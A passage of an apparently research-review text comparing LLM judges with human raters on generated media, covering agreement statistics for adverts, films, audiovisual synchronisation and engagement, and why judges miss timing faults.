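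Individual excerpts show more clearly how the standards differed. When an interviewer said "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The raters gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the interviewer had not explicitly stated any astonishment. Another speaker said only "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker had extensive experience as an educator. The raters gave this 2.22 and the judge gave it 5. In these excerpts, the judge rewarded a close match with the topic and wording, while the raters looked for the speaker's meaning. Han and colleagues chose the excerpts because the disagreement was so large, so they do not show how common such errors are.

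The judge's own coherence criterion was no use for comparing individual interpretations, because the judge gave 59 of the 60 the top score, usually on the grounds that they contained no contradiction.

*Automated scoring of student videos in medical education* (Kıyak, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast within one rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 139 video presentations by medical students on evidence-based medicine, using 12 items worth 95 points in total. An experienced teacher gave an average of 62.0. Gemini gave an average of 87.7 when its prompt contained only the rubric, and 53.5 when it was prompted to mark like a critical expert. With the rubric-only prompt, its marks were closer to the teacher's on mechanical items, such as keywords and referencing. With the critical prompt, it was disproportionately harsh on the items for appraising and synthesising evidence.

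This supports the claim about structural criteria, but not strongly. With only one teacher, there is no measure of how well teachers agree with each other, and a second teacher might also have disagreed with the first about the quality of a student's synthesis. The averages also don't show whether the judge ranked the students correctly. Changing the prompt alone moved the average mark by 34 points, about two and a half times the standard deviation of the teacher's marks.

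### Adverts that reverse the pattern

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Director*, obtained the opposite pattern with generated adverts for invented products. Their judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, received the picture and the sound and scored four criteria:

- Asset fidelity is whether the logo and product match the images supplied.
- Demographic alignment is whether the advert suits its target audience.
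- Marketing appeal covers the opening hook, the clarity of the product's benefit and the emotional effect.
- Visual quality is freedom from faults such as flicker, objects that change shape and impossible motion.

Five people rated each video in a subset of 50 scenarios on the same criteria.

| Criterion | Judge's correlation with people | Human ceiling | Judge as share of ceiling | Judge's mean error | Human mean error |
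|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset fidelity | 0.601 | 0.733 | 82% | 1.016 | 0.644 |
| Demographic alignment | 0.647 | 0.751 | 86% | 0.770 | 0.548 |
| Marketing appeal | 0.570 | 0.737 | 77% | 0.848 | 0.596 |
| Visual quality | 0.345 | 0.705 | 49% | 0.945 | 0.642 |

The judge tracked people much better on marketing appeal than on visual quality, even though marketing appeal is the most subjective of the four criteria. Human disagreement cannot explain the difference, because the ceilings are almost the same. It is also unlikely that the difference arose because the judge and the human raters were compared with different references. The human figures are close to what Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings would predict if each rater were compared with the mean of the other four. If the judge was compared with the mean of all five, that would have helped it only slightly.

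Song and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the fact that people watch a video at normal speed and often overlook a brief glitch, while the judge analyses frames and marks down every glitch. They therefore describe the judge's score as a "strict physical quality gate" and not a direct reflection of what people perceive.

Uniform strictness cannot explain the result, because taking a point off every video would leave the correlation unchanged. Unusual strictness should also put the judge's scores far from people's, but its mean error was smaller on visual quality than on asset fidelity. Strictness could explain the result only if it varied between videos, with the judge penalising some heavily for glitches that people did not notice or mind. The judge would then be measuring something different from what people rated.

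The judge and people also ranked the systems that made the adverts differently on visual quality. The judge gave average scores of 45.3 out of 100 to Kling 3.0 Omni and 50.5 to Veo 3.1, which generate video directly. It gave slightly higher scores, 53.9 and 52.4, to AniMaker and MovieAgent, which assemble videos from separate scenes. People strongly preferred the direct generators, giving them averages of 3.21 and 3.32 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for AniMaker and 2.31 for MovieAgent. The comparison is not exact because the judge's averages come from a larger set of scenarios, but a judge that was only stricter than people would have ranked the systems in the same order.

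This reversal may mean that the judge caught brief faults that people missed, or that people saw jerky movement and awkward joins that the judge missed. To find out which, researchers would need to have people go through the videos slowly and mark each fault, and then compare the lists.

### Defects in finished films

In *StudioBench*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected something close to such a list, though only from the judge. They gave seven language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 160 briefs for films of one to three minutes, along with tools for generating and editing pictures, video, speech and music. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then examined the finished films.

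The judge answers 73 questions about possible defects: 29 about the picture, 21 about the sound, 16 about how sound and picture fit together, and 7 about expression, which covers the film's message, pacing and structure. It does not grade craft. For every defect it finds, it must give start and end times and describe what happens. It is instructed to list doubtful defects rather than excuse them. Separate programs measure loudness, silence, frozen frames and mouth movement, and flag suspicious moments for the judge to confirm or reject.

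Another program converts the answers into one of three levels for each of twelve qualities. The penalty for a defect is normally 1 point for one instance, 1.5 for several, and 2 if the instances cover more than 30% of the film. Seven minor defects carry a penalty of 0.25 each. Fatal defects, such as the wrong person's lips moving, automatically put the film on the lowest level. Otherwise the program averages the penalty over two passes by the judge and compares it with two thresholds. For lip sync, an average of up to 0.5 gets the top level and an average of up to 2 gets the middle one. If the judge finds several moments in both passes when a mouth is out of rhythm with the speech, the average is 1.5 and the film gets the middle level. If it finds one such moment in only one pass, the average is 0.5 and the film gets the top level.

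Nine trained raters, in fixed groups of three, rated the same qualities using written descriptions of each level. The comparison covers 771 films from 116 tasks, with three ratings per film. Weighted kappa measures the judge's agreement with individual raters and the raters' agreement with each other, so the two figures can be compared directly.

| Quality | Judge and rater | Two raters | Difference |
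|---|---|---|---|
| Speech intelligibility | 0.52 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Background audio | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Mix balance | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Voice naturalness | 0.22 | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| Expression | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Clarity and composition | 0.27 | 0.23 | +0.04 |
| Body and object structure | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Motion and camera | 0.14 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| Cross-shot consistency | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
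| Lip sync | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Sound-event sync | 0.21 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Voice-over and music fit | 0.26 | 0.33 | −0.07 |

The judge also scored requirement completion, the share of the brief's demands that a film meets, such as its length or a named landmark. Xu and colleagues give no kappa for this, the most structural quality. By the judge's count, the average film met 98.1% of the demands, so the scores would have varied too little for kappa to be informative.

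Of the twelve qualities, the judge matched people on expression, which requires an opinion about the whole film. It fell furthest behind people on motion and camera, where defects include shaking, sliding objects and stuttering movement.

The human figures cast doubt on the idea that people agree fairly well about audiovisual alignment. Raters agreed no better about lip sync than about expression, and only slightly better about whether sounds matched events. The method may partly explain this, because a rater has to reduce a minute or more of speech to one of three levels, and two raters who notice the same slip may weigh it differently. Most of these films also scored well overall, which tends to lower kappa. Raters might agree much better about a short clip with a single sound.

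Both thresholds for sound-event sync are 3, so the judge never gives the middle level, though the raters can. A film with one late effect, one missing sound and one sound of the wrong kind would lose 3 points and still get the top level. Xu and colleagues chose the thresholds to fit human ratings on 27 of the 116 tasks, so the judge's figures are probably slightly better than they would be on new films.

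Even so, the judge ordered all 21 pairs of models as the raters did, and its average scores for the seven models correlated with theirs at 0.997. MiMo v2.6 Pro inflates this correlation because it often failed to deliver a film, and both the judge and the raters then gave it a zero. But the correlation across the other six models is still about 0.98. Averaging over 116 tasks largely removes errors that are unrelated to each other.

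Much of the agreement remains when the films compared were made to the same brief. For these films, the judge's overall scores had a correlation of 0.656 with the mean of the three raters, compared with 0.692 between one rater and the mean of the other two. Excluding ties, the judge ordered 72.3% of pairs of films as the raters did, compared with 73.7% for a human rater. The judge is therefore good for comparing models and reasonable for choosing between whole films. But its kappa on lip sync is only 0.10, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular film's lip sync needs more work.

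### Which distinction predicts agreement

Whether a criterion is structural or subjective is the weakest of three possible predictors of agreement between judges and people. It fits the results for job messages and acronyms, but not those of either video study. In the video studies, the judges came closer to people on marketing appeal and expression than on flicker or stuttering movement, which are less subjective.

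Whether a criterion can be checked is a better guide to how much raters and judges agree, as long as the question is specific. Gosai and colleagues' yes-or-no criteria produced the highest kappas. In Morabito and colleagues' study, recreating a target image produced the highest correlations, both between raters and with the judge. But raters can disagree even about faults that are easy to point to, such as an extra limb or a mouth that moves in silence. When human raters had to sum up a whole film rather than answer a question about one moment, kappa between them was only 0.26 for body and object structure and 0.24 for lip sync.

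The best predictor of how far the judge falls below the human ceiling on audiovisual content is whether it can perceive the relevant evidence. Three of the StudioBench qualities depend heavily on the exact timing of movement or sound: motion and camera, lip sync, and sound-event sync. On these the judge's average kappa was 0.15, half the human average of 0.30. On the other nine it was 0.30, against 0.34 for people. The judge had the full audio track and matched people on background audio and nearly matched them on speech, so sound itself was not the obstacle. The AI MedEd Observatory, a website that reviews research on AI in medical education, reports that on videos of clinical exams, AI models agreed with human examiners better on visible steps than on spoken ones. Perception may not be the whole reason, since people may also agree less about spoken communication.

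Some of the StudioBench qualities do not fit this grouping. The judge fell short on cross-shot consistency, even though still frames can show whether a character's face changes between shots. It also fell well short on the naturalness of voices, even though it received the audio, which suggests that a judge can receive a sound without perceiving everything a person hears in it.

Perception cannot explain the results for text, because the judge receives every word. If the judge's shortfall on acronyms and interpretations is real, it must come from a difference in taste or in how far the judge reads beyond the literal words.

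## Audiovisual alignment: what the judge can see and hear

LLM judges are much worse than people at detecting faults that depend on exact timing, such as lips that move out of sync with a voice, partly because software discards most of a video's frames before the model receives it. But models also fail to use evidence they do receive. In one test, a model that researchers often use as a judge classified clips as synchronised even when the sound was off by two seconds.

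### From video to tokens

A language model processes tokens, usually pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers, so software has to convert video and sound into the same form. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. A vision encoder, a network already trained on images, divides each sampled frame into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An audio encoder does the same with a spectrogram, a chart of the frequencies in the sound at each moment. Small networks called adapters then convert both sets of numbers into the form the language model uses for words. Some models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, also align sound and picture in time before this last step.

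The judge gets the whole soundtrack but only some of the video frames. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, and a judge that samples two a second gets 20 of them. Every frame adds tokens, which take computing time to process, so developers keep the rate low. Liang and colleagues point out that Qwen3-Omni, the model behind Omni-Judge, was trained on video at low frame rates for this reason. It may therefore make poor use of extra frames.

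The missing frames hardly matter for semantic alignment. If birdsong plays over the thunder video, almost any frame of the storm will show the mismatch. But synchronisation depends on exactly when something happens, and that moment usually falls between two sampled frames.

### A sound 120 milliseconds out

Suppose a cup hits the floor and the sound of the crash comes 120 milliseconds late. A judge that sees two frames a second gets one every 500 milliseconds. If one frame shows the cup in the air and the next shows it broken, the judge can tell only that the impact came between them. If the crash also comes between them, the judge can't rule out perfect timing. This happens when the impact falls in the first 380 milliseconds of the interval, or 76% of the time. In the other 24%, a frame shows the cup already broken before the crash is heard, so a judge with a precise record of when sounds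 occur could work out that the crash is late. At five frames a second, the error is undetectable 40% of the time.

Bad timing is harder to detect with lips than with cups because lips close and open again, and the frames may miss the closure altogether. But a constant delay affects every sound in a clip. With ten separate impacts, the chance that a frame falls between at least one impact and its late crash is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%. A low frame rate therefore reduces the evidence of bad timing but does not always remove it.

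Whether people notice an error of this size depends on whether the sound is early or late. *Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (1998), a recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union, draws on viewing tests in Japan, Switzerland and Australia. On average, viewers could detect sound that was about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late, and found it unacceptable beyond about 90 milliseconds early or 185 late. A 120-millisecond error is therefore well past what the average viewer accepts if the speech comes before the lip movement, but just short of what they can detect if it comes after.

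The average viewer does not notice that sound and picture are out of sync within the 170-millisecond range between the two detection thresholds. Even at five frames a second, frames are 200 milliseconds apart, which is wider than that range. Spacing them 45 milliseconds apart would require about 22 frames a second, nearly every frame of a cinema film. The thresholds apply to broadcast television, and the ITU lists a newsreader as the standard test material, so they may not hold for other subjects, such as a barking dog or someone playing a drum.

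### How well people agree about synchronisation

An average threshold does not show whether individual viewers agree. Goncalves, Mathur and colleagues collected some of the best evidence on this while developing PEAVS, an automatic score for synchronisation (*Perceptual Evaluation of Audio-Visual Synchrony Grounded in Viewers' Opinion Scores*, 2024). They took 200 real videos without faces, such as barking dogs and musical performances, and distorted them in nine ways at ten levels of severity. In some versions they shifted the sound by up to two seconds, and in others they sped it up or muted it at intervals. Raters watched two videos side by side and scored the synchronisation of each from 1 to 5. At least three people rated each pair, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71.

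This is good agreement for a perceptual rating, but the method made agreement easier. Much of the damage was severe, and the most noticeable kind was intermittent muting, which doesn't change the timing of the remaining sounds. Goncalves and colleagues also asked raters to revise the ratings that disagreed most. Those ratings made up less than 2% of the data, so the revisions probably account for little of the agreement.

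Raters in the StudioBench study agreed much less about lip sync and sound effects, but they had to sum up whole films, whereas the PEAVS raters compared short clips, often with obvious faults. People can evidently agree about synchronisation when the fault is large and the clip is short, but it is less clear that they agree about the smaller faults in a good video generator's output.

### Omni-Judge against human ratings

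Liang and colleagues tested an omni-modal judge on output from two such generators, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. They sampled 300 prompts from a collection of real users' requests and generated a ten-second Sora clip and an eight-second Veo clip for each. Six doctoral students rated the clips and could replay them as often as they liked. Five of the nine rating criteria concern alignment, and the other four are the technical quality and aesthetic appeal of the picture and of the sound.

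The study compares the judge with specialised measures as well as with people. Synchformer estimates how far a soundtrack is shifted in time relative to its picture. ImageBind converts sound, pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, and ViCLIP does the same for video and text. The table gives the Kendall correlation (τ-b) with the human scores for the judge and for the best specialised measure on each criterion.

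| Criterion | Judge, Sora 2 | Specialised measure, Sora 2 | Judge, Veo 3 | Specialised measure, Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation | 0.142 | 0.178 (Synchformer) | 0.045 | 0.224 (Synchformer) |
| Sound matches picture | 0.110 | 0.161 (ImageBind) | 0.146 | 0.241 (ImageBind) |
| Sound matches prompt | 0.292 | 0.124 (ImageBind) | 0.224 | 0.229 (ImageBind) |
| Picture matches prompt | 0.142 | 0.073 (ViCLIP) | 0.074 | 0.086 (ViCLIP) |
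| Sound, picture and prompt all match | 0.139 | 0.070 (ImageBind) | 0.203 | 0.216 (ImageBind) |

All these correlations are weak. Without ties, a τ of 0.292 would mean that the judge and the raters put about 65% of pairs of clips in the same order, and a τ of 0.142 would mean 57%. Guessing would give 50%. With 300 clips, chance can easily produce a τ anywhere between about −0.08 and 0.08, so the judge's synchronisation scores for Veo 3 may be unrelated to the human ones. The gap between the judge and Synchformer is too small to mean much on Sora 2, but not on Veo 3.

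Liang and colleagues conclude that the judge is strong on meaning and weak on timing. The Sora 2 results partly support this, since the judge scored roughly twice as high as the best specialised measure on all three criteria that involve the prompt. But on Veo 3, a specialised measure did at least slightly better than the judge on every alignment criterion. For both generators, ImageBind beat the judge at assessing whether the sound matches the picture. Sampling cannot easily explain that result, because a judge does not need exact timing to tell that a barking sound belongs to a dog.

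Subjectivity cannot explain the judge's weakness on synchronisation either. How appealing the audio sounds is largely a matter of taste, yet the judge's correlations for it were 0.253 for Sora 2 and 0.129 for Veo 3, both higher than its correlations for synchronisation.

The judge also scored timing much too high. Its mean synchronisation scores were 4.37 for Sora 2 and 4.27 for Veo 3, while the human means were 3.41 and 3.60. The raters marked clips down for speech from a face whose lips did not move and for typing sounds without moving hands. The judge ranked Sora 2 above Veo 3 and the raters did the reverse, though the differences between the two generators were small.

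The judge was less generous than people on whether the sound matched the prompt, giving means of 2.52 and 2.18 where people gave 3.82 and 3.77. Many prompts mention no sound, and the generators add narration or music. People often accepted these additions, but the judge may have treated them as departures from the request. The judge still ranked clips better on this criterion than on any other.

Liang and colleagues attribute the timing results to the low frame rate, and they tested this by varying the rate from one to five frames a second. They used two versions of the model, one of which reasons before it answers. The reasoning version did better in most settings, but more frames did not steadily help either version. On Veo 3, the reasoning version's best synchronisation correlation was 0.093, at five frames a second, which is less than half of Synchformer's. On Sora 2, its correlation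 at five frames a second was 0.144, almost the same as in the main comparison. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from much denser sampling, however, because it takes more than about eight frames a second to guarantee a frame between an event and a sound that comes 120 milliseconds late.

### One rating per clip, and a sturdier test

Liang and colleagues do not report how many of the six students rated each clip or how well they agreed. Their averages suggest that each clip received only one rating per criterion. An average of 300 whole-number scores is a multiple of 1/300, so to three decimal places it always ends in 0, 3 or 7. All 18 published human averages do. With two ratings per clip, the chance of this would be about one in 260,000, and with six it would be smaller still. The only likely alternative is that the students agreed on a single whole-number score for each clip.

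Each video has only one human rating, so agreement between people can't be measured as a ceiling for the judge, and one student's error or strictness directly affects the reference score. The attenuation formula estimates how much this noise could lower the judge's correlation with people. For synchronisation in Sora 2 videos, the Pearson correlation was 0.167. If single ratings had a reliability of 0.71, the PEAVS figure, the corrected correlation would be 0.167 / √0.71, or 0.20. If reliability were only 0.25, close to the raters' kappas for synchronisation in StudioBench, it would be 0.33. Noisy human ratings could therefore hide a moderate correlation, but probably not a strong one. They also cannot explain why Synchformer did better than the judge on Veo 3, because both were compared with the same ratings.

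In *SyncReward*, Guan, Ba and colleagues (2026) test the same model more rigorously. They collected 1,000 clips from several generators, and more than one professional annotator rated each clip's synchronisation on a three-point scale. The test covers only sounds with a visible source, so it excludes off-screen narration and background music. The table shows Spearman correlations with the combined human scores.

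| Kind of sound | Qwen3-Omni | Synchformer | PEAVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and singing | 0.363 | 0.329 | 0.165 |
| Sounds of visible actions | 0.268 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| Musical instruments | 0.236 | 0.320 | 0.050 |
| Ambient sounds | 0.524 | 0.565 | 0.127 |

Qwen3-Omni did much better here than in Omni-Judge, where its Spearman correlations for synchronisation were 0.156 and 0.050. Combining several ratings removes noise, and clips from many generators probably differ more in quality, which makes them easier to rank. The model still did badly on actions and instruments, where a sound has to coincide with a particular movement. It did best on ambient sounds such as running water, perhaps because the right sound matters more there than exact timing.

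PEAVS almost fails this test, even though its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 with human ratings on the kind of clips used to develop it. Those clips were real recordings with artificial damage. *Beyond Time Shifts* (2026) explains that generated clips have other faults, such as a dog that barks silently or a golf shot that doesn't sound like one. An automatic score can therefore agree with human ratings on one kind of synchronisation fault and provide almost no information about another.

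Synchformer beats the judge on timing, but it has weaknesses. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AVC-Reward* that it estimates a time shift from the mixed soundtrack. If a narrator talks over footsteps, Synchformer processes the two together, even though only the footsteps need to match a movement. A measure that gives one score to a whole clip can also miss a local fault when everything else fits. In *FATE* (2026), where people ranked five generated versions of the same scene, a measure based on Synchformer had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their rankings.

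### Why the same model does better in AVENUE

*AVENUE* (Kim, Jang and Yoo, 2026) reports a far more favourable result for Qwen3-Omni. The benchmark tests systems that edit video and sound on request, for instance by adding thunder without changing the picture, or turning a clip into a cartoon without changing the sound. As a check on the judge, 13 people ranked the outputs of competing systems for 60 edits, which produced 260 pairs of outputs. The judge agreed with an individual person on 67.0% of pairs, and two people agreed with each other on 71.1%.

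Guessing would give 50%, so the judge's margin over chance was about four-fifths of people's. The judge did less well relative to people in two other comparisons. Kim and colleagues held out one person at a time and compared both the judge and that person with the majority view of the other 12. The judge agreed with the majority on 72.5% of pairs, while the held-out person agreed with it on 79.2%. For the full ranking of the systems within each edit, the judge's Kendall correlation was 0.353, against 0.546 for a person.

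Even 0.353 is well above any figure in Omni-Judge, probably mainly because the two studies asked different questions. The human rankings covered whether the system had made the right edit, whether it had left the rest alone, and whether sound and picture were consistent. Kim and colleagues combine these into one agreement figure. A judge can recognise a cartoon style from a single frame, so the figure could be high even if the judge were poor at timing. A separate figure for consistency would still not isolate synchronisation, because that criterion covers both meaning and timing.

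The judge also had more information than the model in Omni-Judge, which scored synchronisation from the clip alone. For most criteria, the judge received the original and edited clips, along with human-checked notes on what should change and what should stay the same.

The comparisons were probably easier too. People and the judge compared different systems' versions of the same clip, and the systems differed widely. One of them, AvED, often left the sound almost unchanged when asked to change it. Omni-Judge's correlations, by contrast, depend on ranking clips of 300 unrelated scenes, all from one good generator.

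Kim and colleagues excluded pairs that the judge could not rank. When it gave two outputs the same score, they had it compare them directly in both orders, and they dropped the pair if the result was a tie or changed with the order. The human figure covers the remaining pairs, averaged over five different judges, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But it doesn't measure how often the judge would be right on the excluded pairs.

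For another experiment, on timing, Kim and colleagues wrote 70 requests that tied an edit to an event, such as adding a car horn at the moment a cat yawns. The judge gave the editing systems only 20 to 29 points out of 100 for timing, so it does not approve of everything. However, Kim and colleagues report no human check of these scores, and a judge that often misses bad timing could also be wrong about good timing.

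### Hearing a sound or guessing it from the picture

If sampling were the only problem, a judge would miss small timing errors but catch large ones. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, using videos of falls, crashes and breakages, where the picture creates a strong expectation of a particular sound. They shifted the soundtrack, muted it, or replaced it with another video's, then asked models whether the sound was on time, whether there was any sound, and whether it matched the picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each change.

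| Change to the sound | Qwen3-Omni, original clip | Qwen3-Omni, changed clip | Gemini 3.1 Pro, original clip | Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 100.0 | 1.4 | 54.9 | 46.5 |
| Muted | 95.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 13.4 |
| Replaced | 75.4 | 37.3 | 93.6 | 18.3 |

Qwen3-Omni's perfect score on the original clips is misleading, because the model also labelled the sound synchronised in 98% of the shifted clips. It missed nearly all two-second shifts. Gaps between frames cannot be the cause, because at two frames a second, about four frames come between an event and a sound that is two seconds late. If the model answers "synchronised" by default, that would also explain why it gave high timing scores in Omni-Judge.

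Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved more like a model that compares sound with picture, because it detected large shifts better than small ones, while Qwen3-Omni did badly on shifts of every size. But Gemini was right about only 55% of the original clips, so it often reported a timing fault where there was none. Both models also described sounds in muted clips. A judge that does this might give the thunder video full marks for thunder that is missing from the soundtrack.

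These answers were labels, such as "synchronised" or "delayed", and a score from 1 to 5 can carry more information. Qwen3-Omni's correlations in Guan and colleagues' test show that its scores vary somewhat with the quality of the timing. Its default answer therefore makes its scores too high and not very sensitive to timing, but they are still of some use.

Training experiments also suggest that Qwen3-Omni receives more timing information than it uses. When Wen and colleagues trained it on clips with altered sound, its accuracy on their synchronisation test rose from 34.3% to 83.1%. When Guan and colleagues trained it on human ratings, its correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.77 across the four kinds of sound. Training could not have produced gains this large if the frames and audio had lacked that information.

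Other tests have found the same weakness in different models. *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding* (2026) asked the model OmniVinci which of four actions in a clip coincided with an added cue sound. Shifting the soundtrack by 4 to 16 seconds changed the correct answer, but the model's answers did not consistently change with it. *SyncRA* (2026) reports that four recent open models often answered as if the original pairing of sound and picture were still in place. In *AVTrace*, Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues (2026) tested five open models and found that a model could describe an event well without being able to identify when it happened. *SVHalluc* (2026) found that open models also had trouble with speech, specifically with telling whether an event appeared on screen as a speaker described it, though Qwen3-Omni did better than its predecessors.

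Most of the models in Wen's test are open, and newer commercial ones may do better. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, the judge in StudioBench, is newer than any model Wen tested and still fell well short of human raters on lip sync.

### What happens to the sound inside the model

Selvakumar and colleagues looked for the point at which the sound stops mattering. They took 500 videos, replaced the soundtrack in half of them with one from another video, and asked a small model, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, to describe what it saw and heard. Its descriptions scored 60% for accuracy about the sound when the videos had their original soundtracks, but only 23% when the soundtracks had been swapped. One clip showed a helicopter over a city with a soundtrack of a crying baby and a child talking, and the model described the sound of the helicopter as "clear and distinct".

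The accuracy scores came from a text-only LLM judge, which compared each description with human-written captions of the video's sound and picture. Two people scored descriptions the same way, and their scores correlated with the judge's (Spearman 0.82 for sound and 0.73 for picture). Neither the judge nor the raters watched the videos, so the correlations show that the judge compares descriptions with captions much as people do, but not that its scores are right about what is in the clip. If a caption left out a faint siren, neither the judge nor the raters would credit a description for mentioning it. This flaw is unlikely to account for the whole fall from 60% to 23%, since the judge scored both halves of the set the same way.

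Information about the sound was still present inside the model. A language model processes its input in layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into the words they most resemble. At the audio positions, Selvakumar and colleagues found words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. By their measure, these words captured 61.4% of the sounds. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 23%, because it only counts how many of the real sounds appear among the words, while a description also has to leave out sounds that are not there.

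A blocking experiment gives stronger evidence because it changes the model's processing and measures the effect. Selvakumar and colleagues asked the model what it heard, and stopped it from using either the audio or the video in selected layers as it generated its answer. When sound and picture matched, blocking the audio lowered accuracy by only about 10%, so the model could guess most of the sounds from the picture. When they did not match, blocking the video in the last layers raised accuracy by about half, almost to the level for matching clips, which means the picture had been overriding sound that the model had already processed.

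Selvakumar and colleagues trace this bias to training. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that processes images and text but no sound. When Qwen2.5-Omni described sounds, 66% of its tokens matched Qwen2.5-VL's top prediction, and 85% were among Qwen2.5-VL's top three. Developers often build omni-modal models on vision models, or train them on data in which pictures dominate, so this reliance on pictures may carry over. The study mainly covers sound events and open models, and it tested descriptions rather than scores. But if judges work the same way, a higher frame rate alone would not solve the problem, because it would add more of the visual evidence they already rely on too much.

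## Engagement: what the judge scores and what viewers feel

The evidence is mixed on whether judges do worst on engagement, even though it depends on the viewer and people disagree about it. On lecture slides, a prompted judge matched human ratings about as well on engagement as on structural criteria, and a model trained on human ratings matched them closely. On stories, however, judges have shown strong preferences that readers do not share. Human ratings are also an uncertain guide to how long people watch.

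### Why content alone is not enough

Engagement changes during a video, but a single score doesn't show when. Suppose 100 people start the two-minute thunder video. In one version, 50 of them leave after 5 seconds and the rest watch to the end. In another, everyone leaves after 62.5 seconds. Average watch time is 62.5 seconds in both, but the first version needs a better opening and the second needs a better middle.

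Viewers of academic lectures behave more like the first group. *Predicting Engagement in Video Lectures* (Bulathwela, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) found that most people left early, while those who stayed past an initial period were much less likely to leave. The paper suggests that viewers need some time to decide whether a lecture is relevant to them. Relevance depends on what the viewer came for, and a judge given only the lecture doesn't have that information.

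Judges also often receive only a record of the experience. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) compares human ratings of interactive stories with those of LLM judges, which read the transcripts. People gave higher scores than the judges did, and the gap was much larger for satisfaction, engagement and willingness to use the system again than for basic narrative correctness. People and judges also ranked the systems differently, which a fixed correction to the scores could not change. Both put Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the top, but several systems in the middle did much better with people than with the judges.

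### A repeatable score

Islam and colleagues used a text-only judge with an engagement rubric that rewards devices such as hooks and analogies. The judge scored ten videos three times each on engagement and two other qualities. All three scores were identical in 26 of the 30 cases, and in the other four a single score differed by one point. Treating the three runs as three raters gives a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.97.

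The high alpha shows that the judge is consistent, but not that it is accurate. A program that scored engagement by counting question marks would also give each video the same score every time. The alpha is also high partly because the videos were so different. Half came from the full system and had an average engagement score of 5.00. The other half came from a version without the component that writes engaging narration, and their average was 1.20.

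Those averages are weaker evidence that the component works than they look, because it adds the same devices that the rubric rewards. The full system used 20 analogies per video and the reduced one used 0.2, so the judge could separate the two groups by recognising analogies. The reduced version's narration was also shorter, averaging 192 words instead of 2,089, and consisted of bare definitions. The judge and the generator came from the same model family, which may have favoured the full system. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that problem and the absence of human learners, and plan a study with 20 students.

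### Lecture slides, where training closed most of the gap

Lim and colleagues provide a better test because people rated all of their lecture slides. Krippendorff's alpha between the three raters was 0.84 for how well the speech matched the slide, but 0.57 for engagement. If human disagreement were the main obstacle, a judge should do noticeably worse on engagement.

The table shows Pearson correlations with the average human rating on 420 slides. GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. MiniCPM-V2.5 is a much smaller model, which Lim and colleagues tested before and after training it on human ratings.

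| Criterion | GPT-4V, prompted | MiniCPM-V2.5, prompted | MiniCPM-V2.5, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match of speech and slide | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Clarity of expression | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Logical structure | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Engagement | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

GPT-4V did no worse on engagement than on logical structure. After correction for noise in the human ratings, its correlations with them are about 0.39 for the match between speech and slide and 0.38 for engagement. It did about equally poorly on both, although people agreed much less about engagement.

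Training raised the smaller model's correlation on engagement from 0.07 to 0.79, so the slides and text must have contained most of the information needed to predict the average rating. The prompted models lacked the raters' standard. The result weakens the idea that engagement is too personal for any judge to score well, at least when the aim is to match an average.

But the dataset made engagement look more predictable than it is. Lim and colleagues trained the annotators together until they reached a consensus, then kept only samples with high agreement. This removed the slides where taste probably mattered most. The model learned the shared standard of three experts, which might differ from that of a class of students.

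The raters also read the lecturer's words instead of hearing them, so a monotonous delivery could not have lowered the score. The researchers had already removed hesitations and repaired the sentences. Lim and colleagues do not state whether the test slides came from lectures outside the training set. If the slides came from lectures in the training set, the model may have done better by learning which lecturers scored well.

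### Video commentary and livestream reactions

In *Assessing LVLM alignment for the Evaluation of Automatic Video Commentary Generation* (2026), Shimomoto, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues tested judges on commentary for everyday videos, some of it by people and some by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same Gemini model and GPT-4o scored the commentary from 1 to 5 for content, helpfulness and engagement. Gemini received the whole video, and GPT-4o one frame per second. A group of 116 crowd workers rated commentaries on the same scales, reading them as subtitles while watching the videos.

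| Rater | Engagement of human commentary | Engagement of AI commentary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.56 | 3.26 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | 2.48 | 3.78 | 1.30 |
| Crowd workers | 3.19 | 3.63 | 0.44 |

Both the LLM judges and the crowd workers rated the AI commentary as more engaging on average, but the judges' preference was three to four times as large. Gemini may have scored its own writing higher, but that would not explain GPT-4o's large preference. The judges' preference was also larger on content, which covers whether the commentary is about what happens in the video. The differences there were 1.00 for Gemini, 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for people.

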